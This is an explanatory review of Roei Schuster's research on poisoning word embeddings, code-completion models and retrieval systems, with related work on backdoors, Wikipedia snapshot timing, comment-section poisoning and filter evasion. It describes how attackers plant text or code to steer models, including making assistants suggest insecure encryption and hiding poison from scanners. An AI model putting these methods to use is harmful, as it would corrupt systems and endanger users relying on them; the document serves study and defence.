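# Roei Schuster's research on poisoning the data that AI systems learn from and look up

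## Before 2020: data poisoning and the argument Schuster's papers make

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes examples in a machine learning system's training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers have studied these attacks since the mid-2000s, first against spam filters and computer worm detectors, and later against image classifiers and language models.

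Roei Schuster is a computer security researcher who has studied systems that draw on text and code from the public. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, changed the meanings that software learns for words by adding short word sequences to its training text. Later that year, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, made programming assistants suggest insecure code. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, studied systems that look up documents before answering a question, and stopped them from answering by planting a single document. Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech co-wrote all three papers. The other Schuster on the first paper is Tal Schuster, who was then at MIT.

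Roei Schuster wrote his doctoral thesis, *Data-Oriented Systems Security* (2021), at Tel Aviv University, according to his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. He did the work for *Humpty Dumpty* at Cornell Tech. Besides his work on poisoning, he has published papers on identifying encrypted video streams from a distance and on detecting what a screen shows from the sound it gives off. By 2024 he was publishing from Wild Moose, a company that sells AI software for investigating outages in online services and was founded in 2023, according to Ynetnews' *Wild Moose emerges from stealth with $7M to transform incident response*. He is its co-founder and chief technology officer, as listed on two March 2026 posts on the front page of the company's blog, *Overcoming Challenges in Site Reliability Engineering*.

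### How the targeted systems work

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, which is called a corpus when the examples are text or code. A simple spam filter trained on ten thousand emails labelled as spam or not spam might end up with a weight for each word, high for "lottery" and low for "agenda". Because these weights come from the emails, someone who can alter the emails can change the filter's behaviour without touching its code.

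An embedding gives each word, or each longer text, a list of numbers (a vector), placed so that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(y, z) = (y · z) / (‖y‖ ‖z‖)

Here y · z is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖y‖ is the length of y. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings use many more numbers per word. In a Wikipedia embedding with 100, Schuster and colleagues found a similarity of 0.8 between "horrible" and "terrible".

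A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Repeating the step produces whole sentences. A model trained on source code does the same for programs, which is how modern code completion works.

The same probabilities give a test for unnatural text. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

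exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) )

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had been choosing among twenty equally likely options each time. Ordinary prose has a much lower perplexity than shuffled words. A perplexity filter removes text that scores above a cut-off, in the hope that an attacker's text will be clumsy enough to exceed it. The filter also removes honest but odd writing, and a stricter cut-off removes more of it.

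Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a language model use documents from outside its training corpus. The system computes an embedding for every document in a store ahead of time. When a question arrives, the system embeds it, picks the k documents with the most similar embeddings, and passes them to the language model along with the question. Shafran and colleagues set k to 5 in most of their experiments. If a diner asks whether a restaurant suits children, the system might fetch five reviews and summarise them. An attacker only has to write a review, and needs no influence over training. Researchers still call this poisoning, although the attacker changes the store and not the model's parameters.

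Security researchers also distinguish attacks by what they break. An integrity attack makes a system give wrong or attacker-chosen output, while an availability attack, also known as denial of service, stops it from doing its job. A spammer attacks a filter's integrity by teaching it to let one particular advertisement through, and its availability by making it block so much ordinary mail that the owner switches it off. The boundary is loose in machine learning. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), for example, classes a method that only raises a classifier's error rate as an availability attack, presumably because a classifier that errs often enough is useless. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) instead separates indiscriminate attacks, which lower overall accuracy, from targeted ones.

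### Poisoning research up to BadNets

The earliest poisoning attacks date from 2006 to 2010, according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of research on attacks against machine learning. In one, Nelson and colleagues put words from ordinary correspondence into spam. A spam filter trained on these messages learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate email.

Worm detectors had a similar weakness. A polymorphic worm is a malicious program that changes its own code as it spreads, so defenders built systems such as Polygraph to automatically derive identifying patterns ("signatures") from captured traffic. One attack added crafted noise to the traffic so that these systems could not produce a useful signature. In another, called the "red herring" attack, the attacker put irrelevant features into the worm, waited until the detector relied on them, and then left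 them out of the copies meant to get through. The spam and worm attackers controlled only what they sent. They did not need to falsify labels, because the defender's own process would correctly mark their messages as spam or their traffic as suspicious. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* credits the red-herring work with first suggesting that an attacker does not need to control the labels.

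A more mathematical treatment came from Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them, and only the examples on or inside the margin, or on its wrong side, determine where the boundary runs. The attacker wants to add one training point that does the most damage. The procedure starts from a copy of a genuine example with its label flipped. The attacker then:

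1. retrains the classifier with the point included;
2. measures its total loss on a separate validation set, the sum over examples of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the true label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the classifier's score;
3. computes in which direction a small move of the point would raise that loss fastest, moves it a little that way, and repeats until the loss stops growing.

Step 3 is possible because the best boundary shifts smoothly as the point moves, as long as the same examples still determine it. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of a small change before making it.

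Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1. In the runs they show, a single added point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above what a random flipped label achieved. The training sets held only 100 images, so one point was about 1% of the data. Results also varied a good deal from run to run. They assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data, and chose the added point's label. They called full knowledge of the data "generally, an unrealistic assumption", and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

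<br>

An attack that raises a model's error rate is easy to notice, because a developer who tests the model on held-out examples will see the poor score and may not deploy it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) avoids this with a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. In the paper's main example, a classifier of US traffic signs labels a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Even after the researchers partially retrained the classifier for Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

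This attacker has far more power than a spammer. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model or downloads a finished one. The malicious trainer may add data, change the learning algorithm's settings or write the parameters by hand, as long as the model has the architecture the customer ordered and passes the customer's accuracy test. For the attack to work, someone must also put the sticker on the sign.

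### The argument in the three papers

Schuster and his co-authors gave the attacker much less. In their data-poisoning attacks the attacker contributes text or code as any member of the public might, and the victims' own inputs are unmodified. No sticker is needed. The case that such an attacker is dangerous runs through all three papers, though none of them lays it out as a single argument. Reconstructed from their introductions, it has four steps:

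1. Outsiders can write to the data that the system uses.
2. What they write survives until the system uses it.
3. They can predict its effect well enough to aim it.
4. The people affected are unlikely to notice.

The first step of the argument, that an attacker can tamper with the data, is the easiest to accept. Large language corpora come from public sources that, according to *Humpty Dumpty*, "can be edited and/or augmented by an adversary". Code completion models learn from open-source repositories, whose owners can change the files. Shafran and colleagues write that "adversaries have an opportunity to add their documents" to document stores, for example through web pages, reviews and customer feedback. Others had made this point before 2020. Biggio and colleagues had observed that an attacker who cannot reach a training database may still supply new entries for it, and *Wild Patterns*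 had warned about poison in large shared data sets.

The introductions give less support for the claim that poisoned data would survive. Schuster and colleagues describe the public sources as "weakly monitored, so the adversary's modifications can survive until they are used". That is plausible for Twitter, but on Wikipedia an editor may undo a strange change before anyone downloads the corpus. The experiments simulate the insertions, so they cannot show how often that would happen. For code, survival also depends on selection, because developers of completion models tend to take popular repositories and the attacker's has to be among them. Survival time is shortest for a RAG system, where the planted document has to last only until the system re-indexes its store and a user asks the question.

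The third step requires most of the technical work, because training is opaque and it is far from obvious which sentences would move a given word to a given place. Biggio and colleagues had solved a version of this problem for a classifier simple enough to analyse with calculus. For embeddings, *Humpty Dumpty* offers formulas over word counts and claims that changes in their values "produce predictable changes in the embedding distances". In the code attack, the attacker instead writes files in which the insecure choice follows a certain context, and the model learns the association. Shafran and colleagues need even less theory, because their attacker can query the live system, read the answers and revise the document, relying on trial and error more than prediction.

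The papers differ most in their evidence for the last step. Schuster, Song and their co-authors write that programmers "are already prone to make these mistakes" by choosing insecure encryption settings, so bad suggestions "would fall on fertile ground". Shafran and colleagues call a refusal to answer "both plausible and not amenable to fact-checking", since language models often decline to answer anyway. Both claims are about human behaviour, and the introductions argue for them from known habits of programmers and language models, without experiments on users. *Humpty Dumpty* makes the corresponding claim about software, that the attacker can word the added text so that a perplexity filter cannot tell it from genuine sentences. That claim does not cover whether a recruiter would wonder why an odd résumé came first in a search.

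An attack needs all four steps, so a defender has to block only one. But different people are in a position to block each step, and they may not see the rest of the attack. A Wikipedia editor can remove a suspicious sentence without knowing which companies will train on the page. A company that uses a ready-made embedding may never see the text it was trained on.

### Five points for describing an attacker

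A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. "An attacker who can poison the data" is too vague to be one, because it could describe either a spammer or a malicious training firm. Five details make a threat model specific enough to compare across papers: what the attackers can write, what they know, what access they have to the system, when the effect appears, and who is affected. The following gives these details for the two best-specified attacks from before 2020.

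| | Biggio and colleagues, 2012 | Gu and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What they can write | One or more training points, with labels of their choice | All training data, and the parameters themselves |
| What they know | The learning algorithm and the training data | The architecture and training data, but not the customer's private test data |
| Access to the system | None beyond the added points | Full control of training; someone must also place the trigger in an input |
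| When the effect appears | After the next training run, on inputs in general | Only when an input contains the trigger |
| Who is affected | Anyone who relies on the classifier | Anyone who relies on the model when the trigger is present |

The 2012 attacker adds little data but knows nearly everything about the system, and the 2017 attacker runs the whole training process, so neither is an ordinary member of the public. The attacker in *Humpty Dumpty* comes much closer, needing only the ability to add text to a public corpus and a sample of that corpus to plan with.

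## 2020: changing what a word means to a model

Many programs treat the position of a word's vector as the word's meaning. For example, a search engine may add "Android" to a search for "iOS" if its embedding places the two words close together. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster and colleagues asked whether someone could control the position of a word's vector only by adding text to a public corpus. If so, one change to the corpus could mislead several programs at once, because developers often build different programs on the same ready-made embedding.

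They attacked GloVe and SGNS, two widely used methods for computing embeddings (SGNS belongs to the word2vec family). Both give each word one fixed vector. They did not test newer models in which a word's vector depends on the sentence.

| | Schuster and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|
| What they can write | Sequences of up to 11 words, added to a public corpus such as Wikipedia or Twitter |
| What they know | The corpus or a sample of it, and usually the embedding method |
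| Access to the system | None, apart from submitting a résumé in one of the attacks |
| When the effect appears | After someone trains an embedding on the changed corpus, on ordinary inputs |
| Who is affected | Users of any program built on the embedding |

This attacker knows much less than the one Biggio and colleagues assumed in 2012, but can still guess which corpus a developer will use, because only a few public ones are large enough to represent English well.

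### A formula linking word counts to distance

To plan the added text, Schuster and colleagues looked for a formula that an attacker can compute from word counts with ordinary arithmetic, and whose value rises and falls with the cosine similarity in the finished embedding.

The starting point is the co-occurrence count C(u, v), which records how often the words u and v appear near each other. In GloVe, each pair of adjacent words adds 1 to the count, a pair two places apart adds 1/2, and so on up to a maximum distance. Words like "the" appear near almost everything, so the expression takes the logarithm of the count and subtracts a correction for each word, B(u) and B(v), which is larger for common words:

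M(u, v) = max{ log C(u, v) − B(u) − B(v), 0 }

First-order proximity measures how much two words occur together, as "polar" and "bear" do. It equals M(u, v) divided by a scaling term N(u, v), which depends on the two words' total counts and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Second-order proximity measures how far two words keep the same company, even if they never meet. To compute it, one lists the value of M for u paired with every word in the dictionary, does the same for v, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. The combined expression is the average of the two proximities:

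sim(u, v) = ½ · M(u, v) / N(u, v) + ½ · cos(M(u), M(v))

Here M(u) is the whole list for u.

The words "horrible" and "terrible" show why the second half is needed. People rarely use them together, since one is enough. When Schuster and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they co-occur with "horrible", adjusting for how common each word is, "terrible" came 3,675th. Yet it was among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible" in a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia. Earlier formulas for embedding distance used only co-occurrence and would have missed this similarity.

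The combined expression worked best for GloVe, which gives the two kinds of proximity about equal weight. For SGNS, second-order proximity alone did somewhat better. Across 250,000 word pairs, the combined expression had a moderate correlation of 0.56 with similarity in GloVe. Even a strong correlation would not show that raising the expression also raises the similarity, which is what an attacker needs to know. Testing that requires changing the text, retraining the embedding and measuring how the similarity changes.

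### From a desired distance to added text

The attack works backwards from the embedding that the attacker wants:

1. The attacker picks a source word and a goal, such as making it the nearest neighbour of a target word, or moving it towards some words and away from others.
2. The attacker translates the goal into a value of the expression, with a safety margin if the source word has to reach a certain rank.
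3. A program searches for a small change in the source word's counts that reaches this value. It starts from no change and repeatedly raises whichever count brings the most improvement for the amount of text it costs.
4. A second program turns the new counts into text. Some sequences contain just the source and target words, and others surround the source word with ten words chosen to give it the target's company.
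5. The victim trains an embedding on the enlarged corpus.

The search usually can't follow a slope towards greater damage, as Biggio and colleagues could, because the slope is flat. If two words rarely appear together, M stays at 0 until the count of their appearances together passes a threshold. The search therefore tries jumps of different sizes. It took 3.5 minutes on average with one graphics card, after about four hours of preparation that the attacker does only once.

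Schuster and colleagues also tried letting the attacker delete words from the corpus. This barely helped on the three word pairs they tested, so adding text seems to be enough.

### How far the words moved

For their main benchmark, Schuster and colleagues drew 100 random word pairs from the 100,000 most common words in Wikipedia. They inserted up to 1,250 sequences per pair into the full text of Wikipedia and retrained the embedding. The rank in the table is the source word's place in the target word's list of neighbours, in a vocabulary of up to 400,000 words.

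| Embedding | Median rank before | Median rank after | Source words in the target's top ten, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 192,073 | 2 | 72 of 100 |
| SGNS | 182,550 | 37 | 35 of 100 |

With 2,500 sequences per pair, the median for SGNS improved to 10.

An attacker who had only a random tenth of Wikipedia did as well against GloVe as one who had all of it, again reaching a median rank of 2. The attack was weaker when the attacker guessed the wrong embedding method. Sequences planned for SGNS brought words in GloVe to a median rank of 110, and sequences planned for GloVe brought words in SGNS to 152. Schuster and colleagues call these effects dramatic, and they are compared with a starting rank near 190,000, but they would rarely matter to a search engine that uses only a word's five nearest neighbours.

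### Résumés, company names and translation

The first application was a search engine for recruiters that expands each query with the nearest neighbours of its words. The attacker adds a meaningless string to a résumé, where it could pass for a Skype or Twitter handle, and poisons the corpus so that the string becomes the nearest neighbour of a term such as "iOS". Schuster and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 résumés and 700 job titles from a mailing list for cybersecurity professionals. The string became the nearest neighbour for 17 of 18 target terms with GloVe, using an average of 661 sequences, but for only 7 with SGNS.

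When the string reached its intended place and the search engine added one neighbour per word, the résumé's median rank improved from 88 to 1 for a search on the target term alone, and from 103 to 6 for a full job title. Because the altered résumés already contained the target term, the experiment shows that a plausible candidate can be moved to the top of the list, but not that an unqualified one can be added to it.

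The second application was named-entity recognition, in which software labels names in a text as people, places, companies and so on. Schuster and colleagues trained GloVe on about 45 million tweets and tried to hide about 65 company names by moving them towards place names. Without an attack, the better of their two recognisers found only 12 of these companies, and the simpler one, which relied on the embedding alone, found 5. The strongest attack reduced these numbers to 6 and 1. The proportional drop is large, but it amounts to only ten detections across both recognisers. The number of companies mislabelled as places is better evidence of the attack's effect, since it rose from 4 to 19 in one recogniser and from 4 to 22 in the other. The smallest attack had almost no effect.

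They also tried the reverse, making a new company easier to recognise. They moved a made-up word towards well-known companies and then gave its vector to the real company names. The better recogniser now found 25 of them, compared with 7 when it treated the names as unknown words. (At this point Schuster and colleagues write that the word moved towards "location names", but their list of parameters has companies, which is what the aim requires.)

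In the translation test, a program matched the English embedding to a Spanish, Italian or German one and translated each word by its nearest neighbour in the other language. The attacker invented an English word and poisoned only the English corpus to place that word near a real one in the embedding, so that the program would give both the same translation. Among the target words that the program translated correctly, this worked for 72% in Spanish, 58% in Italian and 51% in German. The attacker did not need to know which languages the program would use.

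### The cost of filtering

The added sequences are strings of loosely related words, so an obvious defence is a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. Schuster and colleagues tested one on 2 million tweets, using GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. A cut-off strict enough to remove 80% of the attack text also removed 20% of the genuine tweets. When they adapted the attack text to look more natural, removing 80% of it meant losing 70% of the genuine tweets. With half of the corpus filtered out, the adapted attack still placed its made-up words at a median rank of 2, while the unadapted attack failed for most words.

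The adapted attack needed about twice as much text. Malicious text may also be easy to hide on Twitter, because genuine tweets are often ungrammatical. A filter might remove less good text on Wikipedia, but the paper did not test one there.

### Was it the first attack on transfer learning?

Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned from one task or data set in another. Schuster and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is "the first data-poisoning attack against transfer learning". *BadNets* seems to contradict this, since its traffic-sign backdoor survived when the model was retrained for Swedish signs.

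The attacker in that paper supplied the model, though, and so could change its weights as well as its training data. After ordinary backdoor training, the Swedish classifier was right on 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of images with the trigger. To get a larger drop in accuracy, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger, which an attacker who can only post on Twitter couldn't do. The attacker in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) also controls the model, retraining a "Teacher" that victims then download and adapt. Both are cases of model poisoning, in which the attacker changes a model's parameters directly.

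The claim is harder to defend against *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues. They showed that when a developer uses transfer learning, an attacker can determine how the classifier treats a chosen input by adding a single image, even without controlling its label. This data poisoning attack came two years before *Humpty Dumpty*, but it targets the data a developer uses to adapt an existing model. Schuster and colleagues instead poisoned the earlier, public corpus and let the effect carry over into later tasks. Elsewhere in *Humpty Dumpty*, they claim only the first attack on "two-level transfer learning", and that narrower claim holds up in all three comparisons.

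### Can outsiders get text into a training corpus?

Every result so far rests on simulated insertions, which leaves open whether the attacker's text would have survived on the real sites.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how much of Wikipedia an attacker could poison for models trained on it. Developers who train on Wikipedia usually download a periodic snapshot, and a malicious edit captured in the snapshot stays there even if an editor reverts it on the site an hour later. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when it would reach an article. They combined this with 18 months of records on how fast editors revert changes, and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The median for other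 languages was 8.2%.

They made no edits themselves, and they expected account bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Such limits matter for the attacks in *Humpty Dumpty*, which need hundreds of insertions. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker who put one sequence in each edit would need about 10,000 edits to place the 661 sequences of the résumé attack. Putting many sequences in one edit would reduce the number of edits, but editors would spot a block of near-nonsense more easily.

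Carlini and colleagues also found an easier way to poison image data sets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the listed domains had expired, and for $60 an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large data sets. The team looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none. They also reported the Wikipedia weakness to Wikimedia researchers, who acknowledged it. As defenses, Carlini's team proposed taking snapshots in random order or delaying each one so that trusted editors' corrections could be included. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism reverted from 50% to 90%.

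Wikipedia has since become a much smaller part of what large models read. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. In Dolma 3, a recent open corpus for training language models, it accounts for 0.067% of documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which developers build many training corpora, and estimated the chance that a planted comment would get through each stage:

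- 3.4% of pages had comments;
- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text;
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3.

Multiplying these together gives about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Most of the loss comes from pages without comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of planted comments get through, so an attacker would need around 25 attempts for each success.

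The comparison with Wikipedia counts documents, but a planted comment of about 40 words is only a small part of one. The estimate also comes from a simulation. Graf and colleagues replaced comments in archived pages and posted live comments only to their own test sites, so they may have overestimated how many real sites would accept an automated comment.

They tested the effect on models separately, by adding text to the training data that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After further training to follow instructions, the gap shrank from 19 points to less than 3. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, a gap of about 7 points remained. Further training therefore seems to remove much of the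 effect of this kind of poison before a model reaches users, at least at these sizes, which are far below those of leading systems.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from the live web by tracing the output of tools that opponents of AI use against the crawlers that collect training data. One tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and another, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools, including 495 from Nepenthes and 14 from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a published training corpus, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents.

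This confirms that deliberately planted text can reach a training corpus, but it differs substantially from the attack in *Humpty Dumpty*. The tools' developers ran all three sites themselves, so they had no editors or moderators to get past. The page in FineWeb was nonsense meant to waste a crawler's time, not to teach a model anything in particular. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on any of the output.

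Their tests of filters are closer to the 2020 experiments. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, against 42 for genuine text from FineWeb, so a perplexity filter would tend to keep the poison over the genuine text. The public filtering systems they reproduced do not use perplexity. Depending on the system, between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text got through, and the filters removed the rest because of its format, not its errors. A public filter for source code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, close to the 95.0% it passed of files taken straight from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

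## 2020–2021: making code completion suggest insecure code

Like ordinary text, the source code in training corpora comes from public sites where anyone can publish. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Congzheng Song, Eran Tromer and Vitaly Shmatikov asked whether an outsider could exploit this to make a programming assistant recommend insecure code. Assistants at that time showed a short list of completions, ranked by probability, as the programmer typed. The team attacked two models. One was built on GPT-2 and processed code as plain text. The other, a Microsoft design called Pythia, used a program's grammatical structure and predicted only the name after a dot, such as a setting that belongs to a module.

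Schuster and his coauthors considered two attackers. A data poisoner publishes files and waits for a developer to train a model on them. A model poisoner takes a finished model and trains it further on similar files.

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What they can write | Code files in public repositories they own | The model's parameters |
| What they know | A large sample of public code and, to single out a victim, some of the victim's files | The same |
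| Access to the system | None | A place in the supply chain, such as the server that trains the model or the plug-in that delivers it |
| When the effect appears | After the next training run, when a programmer reaches a certain kind of line | Once users receive the altered model, at the same kind of line |
| Who is affected | All users, or those working on a chosen project | The same |

The data poisoner's repository also has to be popular enough for developers to select it. Developers usually judged popularity by GitHub stars, a kind of bookmark that any account can give. About 600 stars put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python, and several websites sold stars. The attacker therefore needs some money or fake accounts as well as the files. Schuster and colleagues did not test whether bought stars would get a real repository selected.

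Model poisoning needs more access, but fewer people are likely to notice it. Software teams usually record and review every change to their code, but they typically keep no such history of a model's parameters, which change with each training run.

### One worked case: the encryption mode

AES, a standard encryption method, scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. A programmer who uses it must also choose a mode, which determines how the blocks relate to one another. ECB, the simplest mode, encrypts each block separately. CBC first mixes each block with the encrypted block before it:

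ECB: Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ)

CBC: Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is a block of the original data, Cᵢ is its encrypted form, E is encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. CBC uses a random starting value in place of Cᵢ₋₁ for the first block. ECB always encrypts identical blocks to identical output, so someone without the key can still see where the data repeats.

The trigger is the place in a program where the programmer chooses the encryption mode, and the bait is ECB. The trigger occurs naturally in the victim's code.

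In a targeted attack, the bait should appear only in the files of a chosen project, company or developer. One test case was basicRAT, a small program for controlling a computer remotely. Its files opened with a standard first line, blank lines and an empty comment, in an arrangement found in only about 0.1% of other files. Before the attack, the GPT-2 model gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8% at the relevant line. Afterwards, it gave ECB 100.0%. In four files from other projects, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

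This result came from model poisoning. An attacker who could only publish files did less well in the larger tests. Although CBC was the better choice here, Schuster and colleagues note that basicRAT did not validate messages before decrypting them, which might have let an attacker recover their contents even with CBC.

### How the attacker builds the files

The attacker first searches public code for lines in which programmers choose an encryption mode. The attacker then inserts similar lines that choose ECB into copies of ordinary files. A model trained on enough of these files learns to predict ECB where a programmer chooses a mode.

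To target a project, the attacker also looks for text that appears near the top of many of the project's files and almost nowhere else, such as a copyright notice or the name of an internal module. The attacker adds this text to the files that use ECB and creates a matching set that uses CBC and lacks the text. This teaches the model to recommend ECB only to the target. Some attacks add a third set that uses the encryption module for other purposes, so that the model stays accurate for those uses.

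Each set usually had 800 files, though the targeted data poisoning of GPT-2 used two sets of 3,000. The files had to be valid Python, since a simple check would catch invalid ones, but they did not have to work, because nobody runs training files.

### What data poisoning achieved

The clean training corpus consisted of 2,800 popular repositories. Schuster and colleagues added the poisoned files, trained the models from scratch, and inserted trigger lines into other files to see what the models would suggest. They tried two baits besides ECB, SSLv3 (an obsolete protocol for secure connections) and a low number of hashing rounds for passwords, which makes the passwords easier to guess. The table shows how often the bait was the top suggestion after the attack. Before the attack, every figure was below 4%.

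| Model | Bait | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, chosen repositories | Targeted attack, other repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 100% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2 | Few hashing rounds | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia | ECB | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 39.5% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

The untargeted attack on GPT-2 clearly worked, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it, because the poisoned models were as accurate on other code as clean ones. The rise from 0% to 100% for ECB is a slightly smaller change than it sounds, because the clean model already listed this insecure option among its top five suggestions every time, and the attack moved it to the top.

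Targeting was much less reliable. With GPT-2, the bait also appeared in a fifth to a quarter of the cases in repositories that the attacker meant to spare. Model poisoning was far more selective, making ECB the top suggestion in 73.6% of cases in the target and 0.3% elsewhere. Schuster and colleagues present targeted poisoning as an entirely new type of attack, but they have little evidence that it works for an outsider who only publishes files. That evidence comes mainly from Pythia and SSLv3, and they tried each bait on only three repositories.

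The ECB attack on Pythia never made ECB the top suggestion, although ECB did appear more often in the top five. Untargeted model poisoning did little better, at 0.1%. The paper does not explain why.

### Were the defences "largely ineffective"?

That is how Schuster and colleagues sum up their tests of existing defences. Two of these try to find poisoned files by looking at a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a file. Activation clustering sorts the files into two groups by their activations and treats one group as poisoned. The spectral signature method finds the direction v in which the activations vary most, and gives each file a score:

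score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

Here r is the file's list of activations and r̄ is the average over all files. The defender removes the files with the highest scores.

Both methods flagged much of the clean code. Depending on the model and attack, activation clustering wrongly flagged 34% to 88% of clean files and caught 73% to 100% of poisoned ones. Spectral signatures wrongly flagged 18% to 90% of clean files and caught 39% to 100% of poisoned ones. These figures overstate how well the defences would work, because the team let the defender use the attacker's own files to set them up. In the best case, spectral signatures caught every poisoned file while wrongly flagging 18% of the clean ones. A developer with plenty of code might accept that loss, but would not know in advance whether a given attack would be that easy to detect.

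Fine-pruning repairs the model instead of cleaning the data. The defender removes the internal units that are least active on clean code, then trains the model a little more on code known to be clean. In the GPT-2 test, this meant removing 80% of the units in the last layer. The defense worked rather well on the data-poisoned GPT-2, where the share of cases with ECB as the top suggestion fell from 100% to 0%, and the share with SSLv3 fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. It worked less well on Pythia, where the SSLv3 share in the targeted attack fell from 96.7% to 33.3%.

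Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by a little over 2 percentage points for GPT-2 and about 7 for Pythia. Schuster and colleagues consider this a significant loss for a completion tool, and the defender also needs a representative set of trusted code. These are good reasons a company might not use fine-pruning, but they do not make it ineffective. "Ineffective" describes the two detection methods much better.

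The paper also left out the obvious test of running a security scanner over the training files. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) showed in *TrojanPuzzle* that one existing scanner rule caught every poisoned file in their own version of the attack. They then evaded such scans by hiding the insecure code in comments and leaving out its most suspicious part. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, had GPT-4 rewrite the insecure code until neither scanners nor GPT-4 itself recognised it as insecure, even when the poisoned model later suggested it. An attacker may not need a repository, since Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, poisoned code assistants through the feedback that the assistants collect from users.

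### Do programmers accept the suggestions?

An insecure suggestion does harm only if a programmer accepts it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an unpoisoned assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested poisoned assistants on professional developers. They gave 30 developers three short tasks without mentioning the poisoning. Ten had a completion tool like the ones Schuster and colleagues studied, ten had a tool that wrote whole passages of code from a description in English, and ten had no assistant. The table shows how many developers in each group made each of two mistakes that the poisoned tools encouraged. The second mistake lets an outsider slip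 commands into a database query.

| | Used ECB | Wrote an unsafe database query |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that writes whole passages | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Completion tool | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| No assistant | 1 of 9 | 9 of 10 |

(One developer without an assistant did not finish the encryption task.)

The tool that wrote whole passages made a large difference for ECB. The completion tool and no-assistant groups differed by only two people, too few to support a conclusion. In the database task, nearly everyone made the mistake with or without a poisoned tool, so a comparison group was needed to tell whether poisoning was responsible.

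Oh and colleagues also observed that users of the completion tool often copied code from the web, which bypassed the tool's suggestions. One of these users, a security specialist, had already chosen CBC but accepted ECB while trying to fix an unrelated error. Users of the tool that wrote whole passages of code mostly checked that the code ran. In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, about half said they always or often trusted completion tools, compared with 12% for tools that write whole passages, the type that did more damage in the laboratory.

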